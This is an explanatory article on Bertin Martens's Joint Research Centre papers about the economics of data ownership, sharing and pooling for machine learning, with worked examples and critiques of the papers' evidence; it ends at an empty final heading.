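# Bertin Martens's Joint Research Centre papers on the economics of data access for AI

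## The papers and the basic economics of data

Between 2017 and 2021 the economist Bertin Martens wrote, alone and with colleagues, a series of working papers on who should be able to use digital data and on what terms. The question mattered in practice to the European Union because firms were collecting data from phones, cars, shops and factory machines, machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) was making those data more useful, and EU law left it largely open who could use them. Martens and his co-authors studied the question using ordinary economic tools, mainly the theory of market failure.

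Martens holds a doctorate in economics from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and was deputy chief economist for trade at the European Commission. He then moved to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, where he led the digital economy research team in Seville, according to his staff page, Bruegel's *Bertin Martens*. He worked on digital questions there for more than a decade, until April 2022, according to a profile by a US think tank, ITIF's *Bertin Martens*. He now works at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels.

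A JRC working paper does not state Commission policy, and the papers of 2017 and 2020 carry a notice to that effect. The notice matters because the papers were written when the Commission was making decisions about data policy. The first paper came out in February 2017, a month after the Commission opened a public consultation on the data economy, and the 2020 paper on data sharing between businesses was meant to inform the Commission's new Data Strategy.

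### The five papers

- **2017-01.** Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer (2017), in *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data*, laid the groundwork by asking whether gaps in the law of data ownership make data markets fail.
- **2018-09.** Martens (2018), in *The impact of data access regimes on artificial intelligence and machine learning*, was the sole author and compared ways of granting access, from exclusive control to free access.
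- **2020-05.** Martens, de Streel and colleagues (2020), in *Business-to-Business data sharing*, examined what keeps firms from sharing or trading more of their data; the other authors were Inge Graef, Thomas Tombal and Néstor Duch-Brown.
- **2020-09.** Martens (2020), in *An economic perspective on data and platform market power*, again writing alone, studied how data help large online platforms to serve their users and also to gain power over them.
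- **2021-06.** Carballa Smichowski, Duch Brown and Martens (2021), in *To pool or to pull back?*, modelled the conditions under which parties choose to pool their data, with health data as the application.

The second half of each paper's number is its place in that year's series, not the month. Martens published 2018-09 in December, for example. Besides these five papers, his entry in RePEc, an index of economics research, lists JRC papers on car data, farm machine data and data that businesses share with governments.

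### Cheap information and the pressure on rights

The 2018 paper begins by arguing that digitisation made information much cheaper and produced more of it than people could take in, so human attention became the bottleneck. Machine learning then lowered the cost of decisions, because machines could do part of the sorting and judging that people had no time for. These changes greatly shifted the relative prices of information, attention and decisions. Martens adds that a large change in the relative price of resources generally puts pressure on the rights to own and use them, which is why rights over data have come under pressure.

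A chain of garages might have ten years of repair records. When somebody had to read the records to learn anything from them, few outsiders would have paid for a copy. Once software can use them to predict which parts will fail, insurers, parts makers and rival garages all have a reason to want them, so it becomes important who can refuse access.

As a precedent, Duch-Brown and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that cheap printing created the demand for copyright, and they cite Britain's Copyright Act of 1710. The argument explains why rights come into dispute, but not which way they should move. Printing led to stronger exclusion, whereas machine learning at least partly favours wider access because it needs large and varied datasets. The Joint Research Centre's broader report *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), to which Martens was a main contributor, gives the example of automated driving,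 where an algorithm may need millions of kilometres of driving data and a human learner needs a few thousand kilometres of practice. The report suggests that as data and the tools for analysing them become cheaper, the need to protect investors may shrink and the case for access may grow. This is a conjecture, and Martens's 2018 paper concludes that it is unclear whether the existing, incomplete rights serve society or the development of AI.

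### Non-rivalry and the need to exclude

The economic case for sharing data rests on non-rivalry, which means that one party's use of a dataset does not stop others from using it at the same time. Martens and colleagues explain this with a car. A car is a rival good because only one person can drive it at a time. If it were non-rival, all drivers could take the same car to different destinations at the same moment, and society would need to build only one.

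The collector pays once to gather data, and each further use costs little more than copying a file. Reuse saves society from paying twice for the same facts, and another firm may use the data to build a service that the collector never thought of. The papers call the saving from reuse "economies of scope in re-use" and distinguish it from "economies of scope in aggregation", the gain from merging complementary datasets.

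Non-rivalry means only that a second user does not make a dataset less useful. That user may still take customers from the firm that collected it. The means of collection can also be scarce even where the data are not. A handful of firms run the main search engines and social networks, so outsiders cannot easily gather the same data. In a footnote, Martens and colleagues credit this point to Krämer, Senellart and de Streel.

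Anyone who wants to sell data needs excludability, the ability to keep others from using something. Suppose a firm spends €1 million on collecting a dataset that costs €1 to copy. If it is the only holder, it can charge buyers close to what the data are worth to them. If a second firm holds the same dataset, each gains by undercutting the other, and the price falls towards €1. Neither recovers its investment, and a firm that expected this would not have collected the data. So non-rivalry makes sharing attractive but also creates a need for exclusive rights, at least when, as Martens puts it in the 2018 paper, data are costly to produce.

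The 2020 paper derives data's lack of excludability directly from its non-rivalry. This is a little hasty, since a good can be non-rival and still excludable. One more viewer of a televised football match takes nothing from the others, yet the organiser can sell the broadcast because it controls who brings a camera into the stadium. Duch-Brown and colleagues use this example of sports rights to show that a market can work without a special ownership right. Data is not inherently excludable either, but data holders can similarly keep others out through passwords, contracts and statutes.

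How much exclusion is needed depends on how much data firms would collect anyway, and the papers differ on this. In 2017 Duch-Brown and colleagues thought the incentive argument weak. Many data are a by-product of another profitable activity. A carmaker, for example, has reasons to collect sensor readings whether or not it sells them. Many firms also earn money from services built on the data without handing over the data themselves, and a lot of data lose their value quickly, so a copier gains little. In the 2020 paper, Martens and colleagues reply to the by-product point that a firm expecting to earn money from data may lower the price of its main service to attract more users and so collect more data. Compulsory free access would remove that motive, and it might also reveal the firm's commercial strategy to its competitors. Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but deciding which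 one describes a given industry requires evidence as well as theory.

### The legal gap

When Martens and his co-authors began, no EU law made anyone the owner of data in general. Two instruments covered parts of the field.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people rights over data that relate to them. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data, and may not use them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. People can retrieve their data, have them sent elsewhere and in some cases have them erased. These rights deliberately stop short of ownership because the GDPR treats privacy as a basic human right, which nobody can sell. Companies cannot claim these rights for their own business data.

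The Database Directive of 1996 grants copyright in the structure of an original database, and a separate 15-year right to makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. The European Court of Justice narrowed this second right in 2004, in a case about British horse-racing data, by ruling that investment in seeking out existing material counts towards it but investment in creating data does not. Duch-Brown and colleagues concluded that this excludes sensor data and practically all other electronic data. A 2018 Commission evaluation, which the Joint Research Centre summarises, put it more mildly, finding that the right does not apply broadly to machine-generated data, connected devices or AI.

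Martens's 2018 paper calls the remaining area a "wide legal no-man's land". Here the data holder has de facto control, guarding the data with technical protection and granting access by contract if it chooses. This control is limited because a contract binds only those who sign it. If a customer leaks the data, the holder can sue the customer but has no contractual claim against a third party who obtains them. Trade secrets law sometimes helps, but only for information not generally known in the trade.

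The holder in this situation gets what economists call residual rights, which are whatever is left once laws and contracts have assigned specific rights to specific people. In economics, the party with the residual rights is the owner. Duch-Brown and colleagues therefore argue that the GDPR makes the firm that collects personal data something like their owner in practice, while denying anyone legal ownership of them. They compare the situation with the California Gold Rush, where miners divided up land before any law governed how to do so. Because every miner had a gun, none could dominate, and the parcels came out fairly even. Power over data is less evenly spread. The manufacturer of a connected machine decides where its sensors send their readings, and can design it to send them to the manufacturer alone.

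Much of the legal debate at the time was about who should receive a new ownership right in data. Duch-Brown and colleagues instead asked how far the Coase theorem holds for non-rival data. According to this standard result in economics, the initial holder of a right does not matter for efficiency if people can trade the right cheaply, because it will end up with whoever values it most. There is good reason to doubt that this holds for data. The best outcome for a plot of land is usually to find the right user, but for a dataset it may be to have many users at once, which a sale to the highest bidder does not guarantee.

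The gap is narrower today. *Using data as a production factor*, a policy brief by Martens reprinted in World Commerce Review, lists the laws passed since, including the Digital Markets Act of 2022 and the Data Act of 2023, and describes their common aim as opening up data locked in technical silos. Even with these laws, Martens (2025) still finds a conflict in EU data rules between exclusive private rights and the wider value of data to society.

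### Market failure and the measure of welfare

To decide whether de facto control is a problem, Martens and colleagues ask whether private markets maximise social welfare, meaning the combined gains of data originators (the people, firms or machines whose activity the data record), data holders and users, including consumers. A market fails when private decisions produce less welfare than is attainable. A refusal to share data is therefore not a market failure in itself. If sharing would cost the holder €5 million in lost business and bring everyone else €3 million, refusing is better for society. If the figures were reversed, refusing would be a market failure unless the parties could strike a deal.

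Competition lawyers mostly use a narrower measure, consumer welfare, which leaves out producers' gains. The same conduct can raise one measure and lower the other. The papers' example is price discrimination, which means charging each customer a different price. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three customers value a data-based service at €100, €60 and €20, and serving one more costs nothing. A seller who must set a single price earns the most by charging €60. Two customers buy, the seller earns €120 and the first customer is €40 better off, for a total gain of €160. If the seller can charge each customer their full valuation, all three buy and the total rises to €180, but the seller gets all of it. Social welfare rises by €20, while consumer welfare falls by €40.

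The wider measure can count a change as an improvement when some people lose, as long as the winners could in principle compensate them, even if they never do. The authors acknowledge that this raises questions of fairness that the measure cannot settle. An arrangement that looks efficient with today's technology may also hold back services that do not exist yet.

The 2020 paper applies this yardstick by treating data sharing as a means to social welfare, not an aim in itself. The Commission's Data Strategy had started from the view that there was too little sharing. Martens and colleagues set out to explain the obstacles but did not make more sharing the goal. They argue that policy makers should step in only where the market fails to deliver the amount of sharing that maximises welfare, counting the costs of sharing as well as the benefits. They expect problems at both extremes. Purely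 private use leaves data underused, while fully open pools, they write, suffer from overuse. That term is odd because data does not wear out with use; the harm they describe is that nobody has a reason to invest in collecting data that everyone can have for free. They think intermediate arrangements are more likely to be best, provided that these are worth the cost of running them.

This test is hard to apply to policy because nobody can observe the welfare-maximising amount of data sharing directly. A regulator has to infer it from what firms would do, and what others would gain, under rules not yet in force. In 2017, Duch-Brown and colleagues had already called such questions largely empirical and offered "no policy solutions yet".

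## Economies of scope: reusing a dataset and merging datasets

Martens and his co-authors explain the gains from data by picturing a dataset as a spreadsheet, with a row for each observation and a column for each variable. The chain of garages mentioned earlier would have a row for each repair and columns for the car's model, its mileage and the part that failed. Recording more repairs adds rows, which makes predictions more reliable. These gains are economies of scale in data. Sensor readings on how hard each car was driven would add columns, and might improve predictions because driving style affects wear. These gains are economies of scope in aggregation. An insurer could also use the same table to set premiums. Economies of scope in re-use are the savings from not having to collect the data again.

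This scheme developed gradually. In 2017 Duch-Brown and colleagues illustrated economies of scope by splitting a table by rows, by columns or both, which confused economies of scope with economies of scale. Martens and colleagues separated rows from columns in 2020 but did not always keep to the distinction. For example, they cite HERE, a navigation service in which several carmakers pool readings from their cars, as a case of economies of scope in aggregation. But a carmaker that joins mostly contributes the same kind of reading from more cars, so by the spreadsheet test the gain is largely one of scale.

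### Collecting once and using many times

Re-use is the older idea. Economists developed it around 1980 to explain why one firm makes several products. The condition is

C(n1, n2) < C(n1) + C(n2)

where C is cost and n1 and n2 are the amounts of two products. Making both together costs less than making each on its own, typically because they share an input, such as a machine that would otherwise stand idle for part of the day.

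Suppose that collecting a dataset costs €1 million and building a service on it costs another €100,000. Two firms that each collect the data and build a service spend €2.2 million in total, but only €1.2 million if they share one dataset. Because data is non-rival, a dataset can support any number of services, unlike a machine with limited hours, so each further service saves another €1 million.

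The inequality does not determine who should produce the second service. David Teece, one of the economists behind the concept, argued that in a well-functioning market the owner of spare capacity can rent it out, so a firm that enters a second line of business itself may be doing so because it cannot easily trade the input. Martens and six co-authors repeat this argument in *Economies of scope in data aggregation* (Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown et al., 2023), the fullest statement of the theory. By this reasoning, companies with large datasets may keep expanding into new markets partly because data are hard to sell.

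### Learning from two datasets together

The papers' analysis of data aggregation draws on the economics of learning. In Sherwin Rosen's 1983 model, a worker can learn one skill or two. Each skill has a fixed learning cost, which the worker recovers by using the skill on the job. A worker with two skills has to divide the working day between them, so the second skill adds to training costs without adding to income, and it is better to specialise. This changes if learning one skill reduces the cost of learning the other. Duch-Brown and colleagues give the example of studying French together with French literature, which overlap a great deal, whereas French and Chinese do not.

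Martens and colleagues apply the idea to software that learns from data. Two related datasets yield more when analysed together, and analysing a larger table often costs little extra. The analogy is loose in one respect, since Rosen's worker specialises because hours are limited and a dataset has no such limit, but this difference if anything strengthens the case for breadth.

The idea of economies of scope from merging datasets also draws on a theorem about comparing the information in experiments, which the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. In the simplified version that Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues use, one dataset is more informative than another if it contains everything in the other and something more. A merged dataset is therefore more informative than either of its parts, unless one part already contains the other. The theorem ignores the cost of extracting the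 information. It also assumes, in effect, that the user can ignore useless columns, which machine learning models cannot always do. With a limited number of rows, a model may pick up chance patterns in irrelevant variables, which makes its predictions worse. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues therefore expect gains only from complementary variables, because a column that nearly duplicates an existing one adds almost nothing and a column unrelated to the outcome adds noise.

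Martens's papers illustrate complementarity with prices and quantities. Suppose one file lists a shop's weekly price for a product and another lists the number of units sold. The price rises from €10 to €11, and sales fall from 1,000 units to 800. Each file shows only one of these changes. By matching the files by week, the shop can calculate that revenue fell from €10,000 to €8,800 and estimate a price elasticity of about −2, meaning that a 1% price increase reduces unit sales by about 2%. If it also knows its costs, it can work out whether the increase raised its profit. The estimate assumes that nothing else affected sales that week, and the shop can match the files only because both identify the product and the week in the same way.

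### Wide diffusion and large pools

Economies of scope in re-use are a reason to give wide access to data, while those in aggregation are a reason to combine data in large pools. If a hospital, a pharmacy chain and an insurer each give their files to different firms, the data are widely shared, but nobody can match a patient's diagnosis with prescriptions and costs.

A large data pool can also give its operator power. Martens and colleagues point out that a firm with a strong data position in one field can expand into a related field more cheaply than a newcomer, as Google did when it moved from search into maps and navigation. *Entry deterrence by exploiting economies of scope in data aggregation* (Guijarro, Vidal and Pla, 2025) models an incumbent that merges its exclusive data with data that a challenger could also buy. In the model, the incumbent keeps the challenger out unless the exclusive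 data are costly and the economies of scope are low.

Martens and colleagues think that wide access and large pools are compatible, since several overlapping pools can compete with each other. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues add that a pool's size is separate from who controls it, since many parties could hold rights to use a pool that none of them controls. A pool can also provide results instead of the data itself. *Data sharing or analytics sharing?* (Carballa-Smichowski, Lefouili and colleagues, 2025) compares platforms that give firms access to each other's data with platforms that provide only the results of a joint analysis. Access lets a firm use the others' data alongside its own, while providing only results improves privacy and security because less data is transmitted.

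Whether firms would want to join such a pool is a separate question. Martens still based his argument on the gains from both reusing and merging datasets in *Using data as a production factor*, a policy brief Bruegel published in January 2025. The importance of aggregation depends on how much it improves predictions.

### A test on Dutch health data

Hocuk, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Economies of scope in the aggregation of health-related data*, JRC working paper 2021-01, when there was little direct evidence on it. A later version, with Martens and two JRC economists as additional authors, appeared in *Information Economics and Policy* in 2025. The figures below come from the October 2023 version, by Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues.

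The researchers started from a panel of about 5,000 Dutch households that answer regular online surveys on health, work, income and family life. They added official records of prescribed medicines, using an identifier that links the two sources. They had also selected records on mental health care, social assistance and disability benefits, but dropped them because too few panel members appeared in them. Only 512 of the 2,007 survey variables remained after cleaning. Preparing data for a new purpose takes work, even though copying them may be almost free. The final table had 807 variables and 22,792 observations.

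The researchers trained models to predict how people rated their own health and how far health problems had hindered their activities. They kept the rows fixed and used a random 5% of the variables, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. The models were logistic regression, which weighs the variables in a single equation, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They repeated the exercise with two survey periods, two random seeds and three rules for dropping correlated variables. They report 864 runs after leaving out the smallest sets of variables, although their breakdowns add up to 848.

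They judged each run by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For a category such as "poor health", precision is the share of people placed there by the model who really belong there. Recall is the share of people belonging there whom the model found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 60% precision and 40% recall scores 48 out of 100, which is about the average in the study.

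A regression then relates the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the share of variables used. Its coefficient is an elasticity, the percentage change in the score when the number of variables rises by 1%. Three versions of the regression gave 0.091, 0.087 and 0.132. These estimates imply that doubling the number of variables raises the score by about 6% to 10%, for example from 48 to between 51 and 53.

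The upper figure is too high to serve as an average. In the regression that produced it, the coefficient of 0.132 applies to logistic regression predicting self-rated health from five years of data. For a random forest predicting hindered activities from the same five years, the coefficients add up to 0.059, so doubling the number of variables adds only about 4%. Separate estimates of the elasticity for each of the 48 models averaged 0.085.

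They conclude that the share of variables is the main influence on accuracy, because switching from logistic regression to a random forest adds only 0.09 points. This misreads their equation, which is in logarithms. A coefficient of 0.09 means that switching raises the score by about 9%, more than the 6.5% gained by doubling the variables.

To test complementarity, the researchers dropped one of every pair of variables whose correlation exceeded a cut-off. The elasticity was 0.114 with a cut-off of 0.5, 0.071 with 0.7 and 0.069 with 0.9, which fits the theory that variables add more when they overlap less. But the 0.5 cut-off did not produce better predictions. With half of the variables, the fitted equations imply a score of about 47 for the 0.5 cut-off and about 50 for the 0.9 cut-off, and the score for 0.5 is also lower at every other share. Dropping the overlapping variables seems to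 have removed useful information too.

### How far the result goes

Hocuk and colleagues wrote that, if economies of scope in aggregation exist, a pool is worth more than the sum of its separate datasets. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues express a condition of this kind as

f(x1 + x2) > f(x1) + f(x2)

where f counts the pieces of useful information that a dataset yields. The price and quantity files meet it, because the elasticity is in neither file. For accuracy the authors use a weaker condition:

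f(x1 + x2) > max{f(x1), f(x2)}

Here the merged data only have to score higher than the better of the two datasets. This is sensible for a score with a maximum of 100, since two datasets that score 60 each cannot score 120 together. But a pool can pass this test and still add less than the sum of the two datasets' separate gains. Suppose that guessing without data scores 35, one dataset raises this to 45, the other raises it to 44, and the two together raise it to 49. The pool passes the test with a gain of 14 points, but the separate gains of 10 and 9 add up to 19.

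So the Dutch results do not show that data pools are worth more than the sum of their parts. Guijarro and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as support for assuming economies of scope, but their model assumes this stronger kind. In its standard setting, two datasets of size one count as a dataset of size seven once merged. The Dutch estimates also do not show what the medicine records added to the survey. The variables were drawn at random from an already assembled table, so the estimates show the effect of more columns in general.

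Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues divided the runs into four groups by the share of variables used and estimated the elasticity in each. They report increasing returns up to the third quartile, at about 69% of the variables, and diminishing returns after that.

| Share of variables used | Regression 1 | Regression 2 | Regression 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.112 (0.016) | 0.096 (0.016) | 0.193 (0.036) |
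| Second quarter | 0.117 (0.028) | 0.114 (0.028) | 0.130 (0.055) |
| Third quarter | 0.132 (0.039) | 0.131 (0.039) | 0.141 (0.079) |
| Highest quarter | 0.009 (0.027), probably a misprint for 0.099 | 0.100 (0.027) | 0.117 (0.048) |

The elasticity rises over the first three groups in two of the regressions. In Regression 3, it starts at its highest value, drops and then barely moves. The standard errors are also large compared with the differences. In Regression 1, the rise from 0.112 to 0.132 is about half its standard error. The runs share the same people and many of the same variables, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A flexible curve fitted as a check was a straight line in logarithms, which means a constant elasticity.

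Increasing returns usually means that each additional variable adds more than the one before, and the study's own theory section defines the term this way. Even a rising elasticity would not be enough to show this. The gain from one more percentage point of variables equals the elasticity times the score, divided by the share already in use. At 30% of the variables, Regression 1 gives 0.112 × 46 / 30, or about 0.17 F1 points. At 65% it gives 0.132 × 50 / 65, or about 0.10. Each added percentage point therefore raised the score by less, even in the range where the study reports increasing returns. Adding variables did help, and a pool may still be worthwhile if adding them costs little, but this study gives little reason to think that the gains accelerate.

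It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond subjective outcomes. The authors also tried to predict chronic lung disease and the use of respiratory medicine, but the spread of the scores changed too much with the number of variables for reliable estimates. They attribute this to a few key variables that predict such outcomes, so that accuracy jumps when a random draw includes them. If that is right, someone trying to predict such an outcome needs access to a few particular variables more than to a large pool of data.

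### Other evidence on returns to data

Most earlier studies looked at adding rows to a dataset and found diminishing or constant returns. In a well-known 2019 study of Amazon's sales forecasts, Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that combining historical data from several product markets did not make the forecasts more accurate. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues attribute this to weak complementarity between the markets. This is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact. Without a separate measure of complementarity, one could explain any disappointing merger of datasets in the same way.

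Schaefer (2025), in *When Should we Expect Non-Decreasing Returns from Data in Prediction Tasks?*, offers a reason why columns may behave differently from rows. The model assumes normally distributed variables and so many observations that the firm knows exactly how the variables relate to each other. If the correlations between variables average zero, the expected prediction error, as a share of the variation in the outcome, is

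1 − k × Var(ρ) × E[1 / (1 − R²)]

Here k is the number of predictors, Var(ρ) is the variance of the correlations, E denotes an average, and R² is the share of the variation that k − 1 predictors explain. Adding predictors raises R² and the last term, so the error falls faster and faster. Roughly, the existing variables help filter out the part of a new one that is unrelated to the outcome. Returns first fall and then rise if the variables overlap on average, but fall throughout if all correlations are nearly the same.

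Schaefer tested this on a million film ratings, treating each film as a variable. As the number of films with at least 100 ratings grew to 2,000, the returns fell at first and then rose. The total number of ratings grew faster than the number of films, so the test did not completely isolate the effect of adding variables, though Schaefer shows that the extra ratings alone are unlikely to explain the pattern. Schaefer also cites the Dutch health work as consistent with increasing returns, although the marginal gains there fell. The model allows for this, because overlapping variables can produce diminishing returns over a long stretch.

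Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, studies rows and columns together. In the simplest version of this model, the value of a large dataset is approximately

V = S × σ² / (1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

where n is the number of observations, σ² is the variance of the outcome and S is the strength of the signal, which grows with what the firm knows about each person. Take a weak signal of 0.01. With 99 observations, the data remove 0.5% of the prediction error. Twice as many remove 0.67%, and no number can remove more than 1%. Doubling the signal with the original 99 observations removes 1.3%. When both are scarce, knowing more about each person makes extra observations more valuable, but when both are abundant, one replaces the other. Colla Rizzi infers that compulsory data sharing may help most in industries where firms are still short of both. This is a theoretical result,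 and Colla Rizzi does not test it on new data.

These models assume that the additional data come from the same population as the rest, but real pools often combine dissimilar sources. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding training data from dissimilar sources in health care sometimes reduced overall accuracy. The value of merging datasets also depends on which variables they contain. Carballa-Smichowski and colleagues suggest that companies could merge data on consumer behaviour with personal health data to improve care. But *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) cautions that digital and administrative data may be less useful than survey answers for predicting how people's lives turn out. It argues that such predictions will probably remain poor in general, partly because some of the error is irreducible.

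## Why markets may share too little data

Even where re-using or merging data would benefit society, the firm that holds them decides whether to allow it. In the 2020 paper on data sharing between businesses, Martens and colleagues study this decision with a simple model. Firm 1 has collected a dataset, D1, which has no close substitute, and uses it to produce a service, S1. Either Firm 1 or another company, Firm 2, could also use D1 to produce a second service, S2, which depends on economies of scope in re-use. A third service, S3, would require merging D1 with Firm 2's dataset, D2, and so depends on economies of scope in aggregation.

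### Whether the second service competes with the first

Firm 1's interest in S2 depends on how S2 affects sales of S1. Carmakers are reluctant to share maintenance data because independent garages could use it to compete with the carmakers' official dealers for repairs. Navigation and insurance complement the car, so if data make these services better or cheaper, the car becomes more attractive and the carmaker has a reason to share. S2 can also have no effect on sales of S1. A city can use location data from mobile phones to manage traffic without affecting demand for phone services, so whatever the city pays is extra income for the phone operator.

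A competitor might offer to pay Firm 1 for its lost sales. A textbook example, which is not the paper's own, shows why this may not work. Let demand for the service be

Q = 1 − P

where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, and ignore all costs. A monopolist earns most at a price of 1/2, where it sells 1/2 and earns 1/4. Buyers gain another 1/8, because all but the last of them would have paid more. The total surplus, which is the sum of the two, is 3/8. If Firm 2 obtains the data and sells an identical service, competition drives the price down to zero. Total surplus rises to 1/2, but the buyers get all of it, and Firm 2 has no profit from which to compensate Firm 1.

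Firm 1 could instead charge Firm 2 a royalty of 1/2 on each unit sold. The price would then stay at 1/2, and buyers would gain nothing from the sharing. The firms have more room for a deal that also helps buyers if S2 is better than S1 or appeals to different customers.

Firms often do not know in advance whether sharing data will help or hurt them. Taxi and public transport companies that contribute data to a city's mobility app may attract more passengers, but e-scooter and ride-hailing firms could use the same data to take passengers from them. This uncertainty may itself discourage sharing.

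### Selling, foreclosing or merging

If S2 is profitable for Firm 1, Firm 1 can produce the service itself or sell Firm 2 access to the data. Its bargaining position depends on whether Firm 2 can get similar data elsewhere. For example, insurers and navigation firms can get location data, perhaps of lower quality, from phone operators, which limits what a carmaker can charge them. If Firm 2 has no other source, Firm 1 can charge a monopoly price.

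If Firm 1 can set a separate price for each buyer, it can supply all of them and keep most of the gain, which is mainly a fairness problem. If it cannot set separate prices, it may earn more from an exclusive contract with one buyer, since the data are worth more to a firm whose rivals lack them. Shutting out rivals this way, which economists call foreclosure, reduces both competition and re-use of the data.

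Firm 1 may also merge with Firm 2. One advantage for buyers is a lower price. Suppose Firm 2 is the only producer of S2 and faces the demand curve above. Firm 1 does best by charging 1/2 for the data needed for each unit. Firm 2 then adds its own margin, charges 3/4 and sells 1/4. A merged firm adds only one margin, so it charges 1/2 and sells twice as much.

Martens and colleagues also suggest that a merger can get round legal limits on reselling personal data. This is doubtful as a general rule, since the GDPR's limits on the purposes of processing also bind a merged firm. They cite a 2020 model by the economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, in which a merger benefits consumers if the firms could not otherwise have traded the data, because it brings the data into the market for S2. If the firms could have traded the data anyway, the merger weakens the incentive to collect it,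 which harms S2.

As a middle option between selling the data and merging, Firm 1 can let Firm 2 experiment with the data on Firm 1's own servers for a limited time. The two firms need to agree beforehand how to split any profit. Otherwise, Firm 1 can wait for the experiment to succeed, cut off access and use Firm 2's idea.

### When two owners must agree

S2 may also need an input that Firm 1 lacks. If many suppliers offer the input, Firm 1 can buy it or sell the data to a firm that already has it. If a single owner controls the input, that owner and Firm 1 face an anti-commons problem, in which each can withhold or charge for something that is useful only in combination with what the other holds. S3 raises the same problem when both datasets are unique.

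Martens and colleagues give no numbers, but the demand curve above can illustrate this too. Suppose a service needs one unit of each of two inputs, and demand depends on their total price. A single owner of both charges 1/2 in total. If two owners set their prices separately and both start at 1/4, each earns 1/4 × 1/2, or 8/64. If the first owner then raises its price to 3/8, sales fall to 3/8 and it earns 9/64. The second owner's income falls to 6/64, but that loss doesn't affect the first. The second owner has the same incentive to raise its price, and at least one owner can gain by changing its price unless both charge 1/3.

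| Arrangement | Total price | Sales | Owners' income | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One owner of both inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Two separate owners | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 5/18 |

Separate ownership leaves both buyers and owners worse off than monopoly does, and the harm grows with the number of owners. With four owners, the total price is 4/5 and sales are only 1/5. Free access looks best in the table because the example leaves out the cost of collecting the data.

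The paper attributes this outcome to "Nash bargaining", but in the example it arises because the owners do not bargain. If they negotiated a joint price, they could charge 1/2 and share the additional income. So the size of the anti-commons problem depends on how hard it is for the owners to agree. In 2017 Duch-Brown and colleagues wrote that de facto control of data often leads to anti-commons problems, but the theory alone cannot establish how often.

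The navigation service HERE is a counterexample. Each carmaker receives readings only from cars of its own brand, which makes it hard to map traffic congestion accurately. Several carmakers needed such a map and none could make a good one alone, so they agreed to pool their data without being legally required to.

The car industry also has an example of failed data sharing. A group of carmakers proposed a common standard, the Extended Vehicle, for passing data from connected cars to repairers and other service firms, but left these firms out of the discussions. The service firms refused to take part because they thought the design would expose their confidential information to the carmakers. The two sides were partly competitors, as in the case of maintenance data.

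Firms of unequal size can find it easier to agree to share data, because a dominant firm can offer a small one more than the small firm's data are worth on their own and still profit from the combined data. The data get used, but the dominant firm may keep nearly all of the gain.

### Benefits, contracts and information

Another obstacle, besides market power, is that data holders may gain little from sharing. A database that combined records from many private clinics could help researchers trace disease patterns and develop treatments, but most of the benefit would go to patients and the public, whom a contributing clinic cannot charge. The clinic might even lose business if others used the database to compare its efficiency with its competitors'.

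Martens and colleagues first say that compulsory sharing is the only way around this problem, but later describe a commercial alternative. In Britain, a public health service group gave Google's AI company DeepMind access to a large pool of patient data. In return, the group and its patients were to get free advisory services, and Google could sell similar services to others. Finland made sharing compulsory for certain providers, and a government agency opens the pooled data to medical researchers. Martens and colleagues see it as an advantage that the Finnish approach serves many users rather than just one firm. Martens has since called the European Health Data Space, the EU's scheme for sharing health data, almost ideal for re-use and pooling.

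Incomplete contracts may also discourage data sharing. No contract can cover every future use of a dataset, and a party may try to renegotiate when something unexpected happens. For an ordinary good, the owner bears any cost that the contract leaves open, but data have no legal owner, and a contract does not bind outsiders who obtain leaked data. The paper gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used data on Facebook users for purposes and for a period that Facebook had not agreed to. According to the paper, Facebook had an agreement requiring deletion but was lax in enforcing it. The case illustrates poor enforcement more than the lack of a right against third parties, but it also shows why a firm may hesitate to hand over sensitive data.

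Even a sound contract costs money to negotiate and monitor, and the parties first have to find each other. Data are also hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge them without seeing them, and has no reason to pay afterwards, a problem known as the Arrow information paradox. Duch-Brown and colleagues note that sellers can get round it by differentiating the data they offer. If these transaction costs stay high, firms will keep data in-house, which favours large firms with many uses for them. But when these costs prevent a deal, the market has failed only if a cheaper arrangement is possible, because negotiation uses up real resources.

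### Who joins a data pool

The model of Firm 1 and Firm 2 has only two parties, whereas a health data pool may need dozens. In the 2021 paper, Carballa Smichowski and colleagues model the choice of whether to pool data for any number of parties. They start from a basic pooling decision and add complications. Pooling may be a zero-sum game, in which one member's gain is another's loss. Several pools may compete, so that a party can choose among them or stay out. Members may also harm each other within a pool. They derive the conditions under which parties pool their data in each setting, and then examine why parties may pool less than would be best.

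A data pool may not form if one member would lose from it, even when the members would gain overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that three clinics would each save €30,000 from a joint analysis that requires data from all of them, and that each would spend €10,000 preparing its data. The analysis would also show that clinic A gets better results than clinic C, so patients who bring in €25,000 in profit would move from C to A. Clinic A would gain €45,000 and clinic B €20,000, but clinic C would lose €5,000. Clinic C therefore refuses to join, and the clinics miss out on a combined gain of €60,000.

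Clinic A could solve the problem by paying Clinic C €10,000. Martens and colleagues propose this kind of compensation within a pool, and note that it is easier when the total gain is growing. But the clinics would have to predict their gains and losses before seeing the results. The economists Prüfer and de Bijl argue that formulas for fair shares fail in practice, according to PYMNTS's *Economists Say Voluntary Data Sharing Won't Save Competition*. They also argue that dominant firms have no incentive to share, and that those that join a voluntary pool contribute poor or outdated data. HERE's success is compatible with this argument because each of its members lacked enough data of its own.

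### Who should control consumers' data

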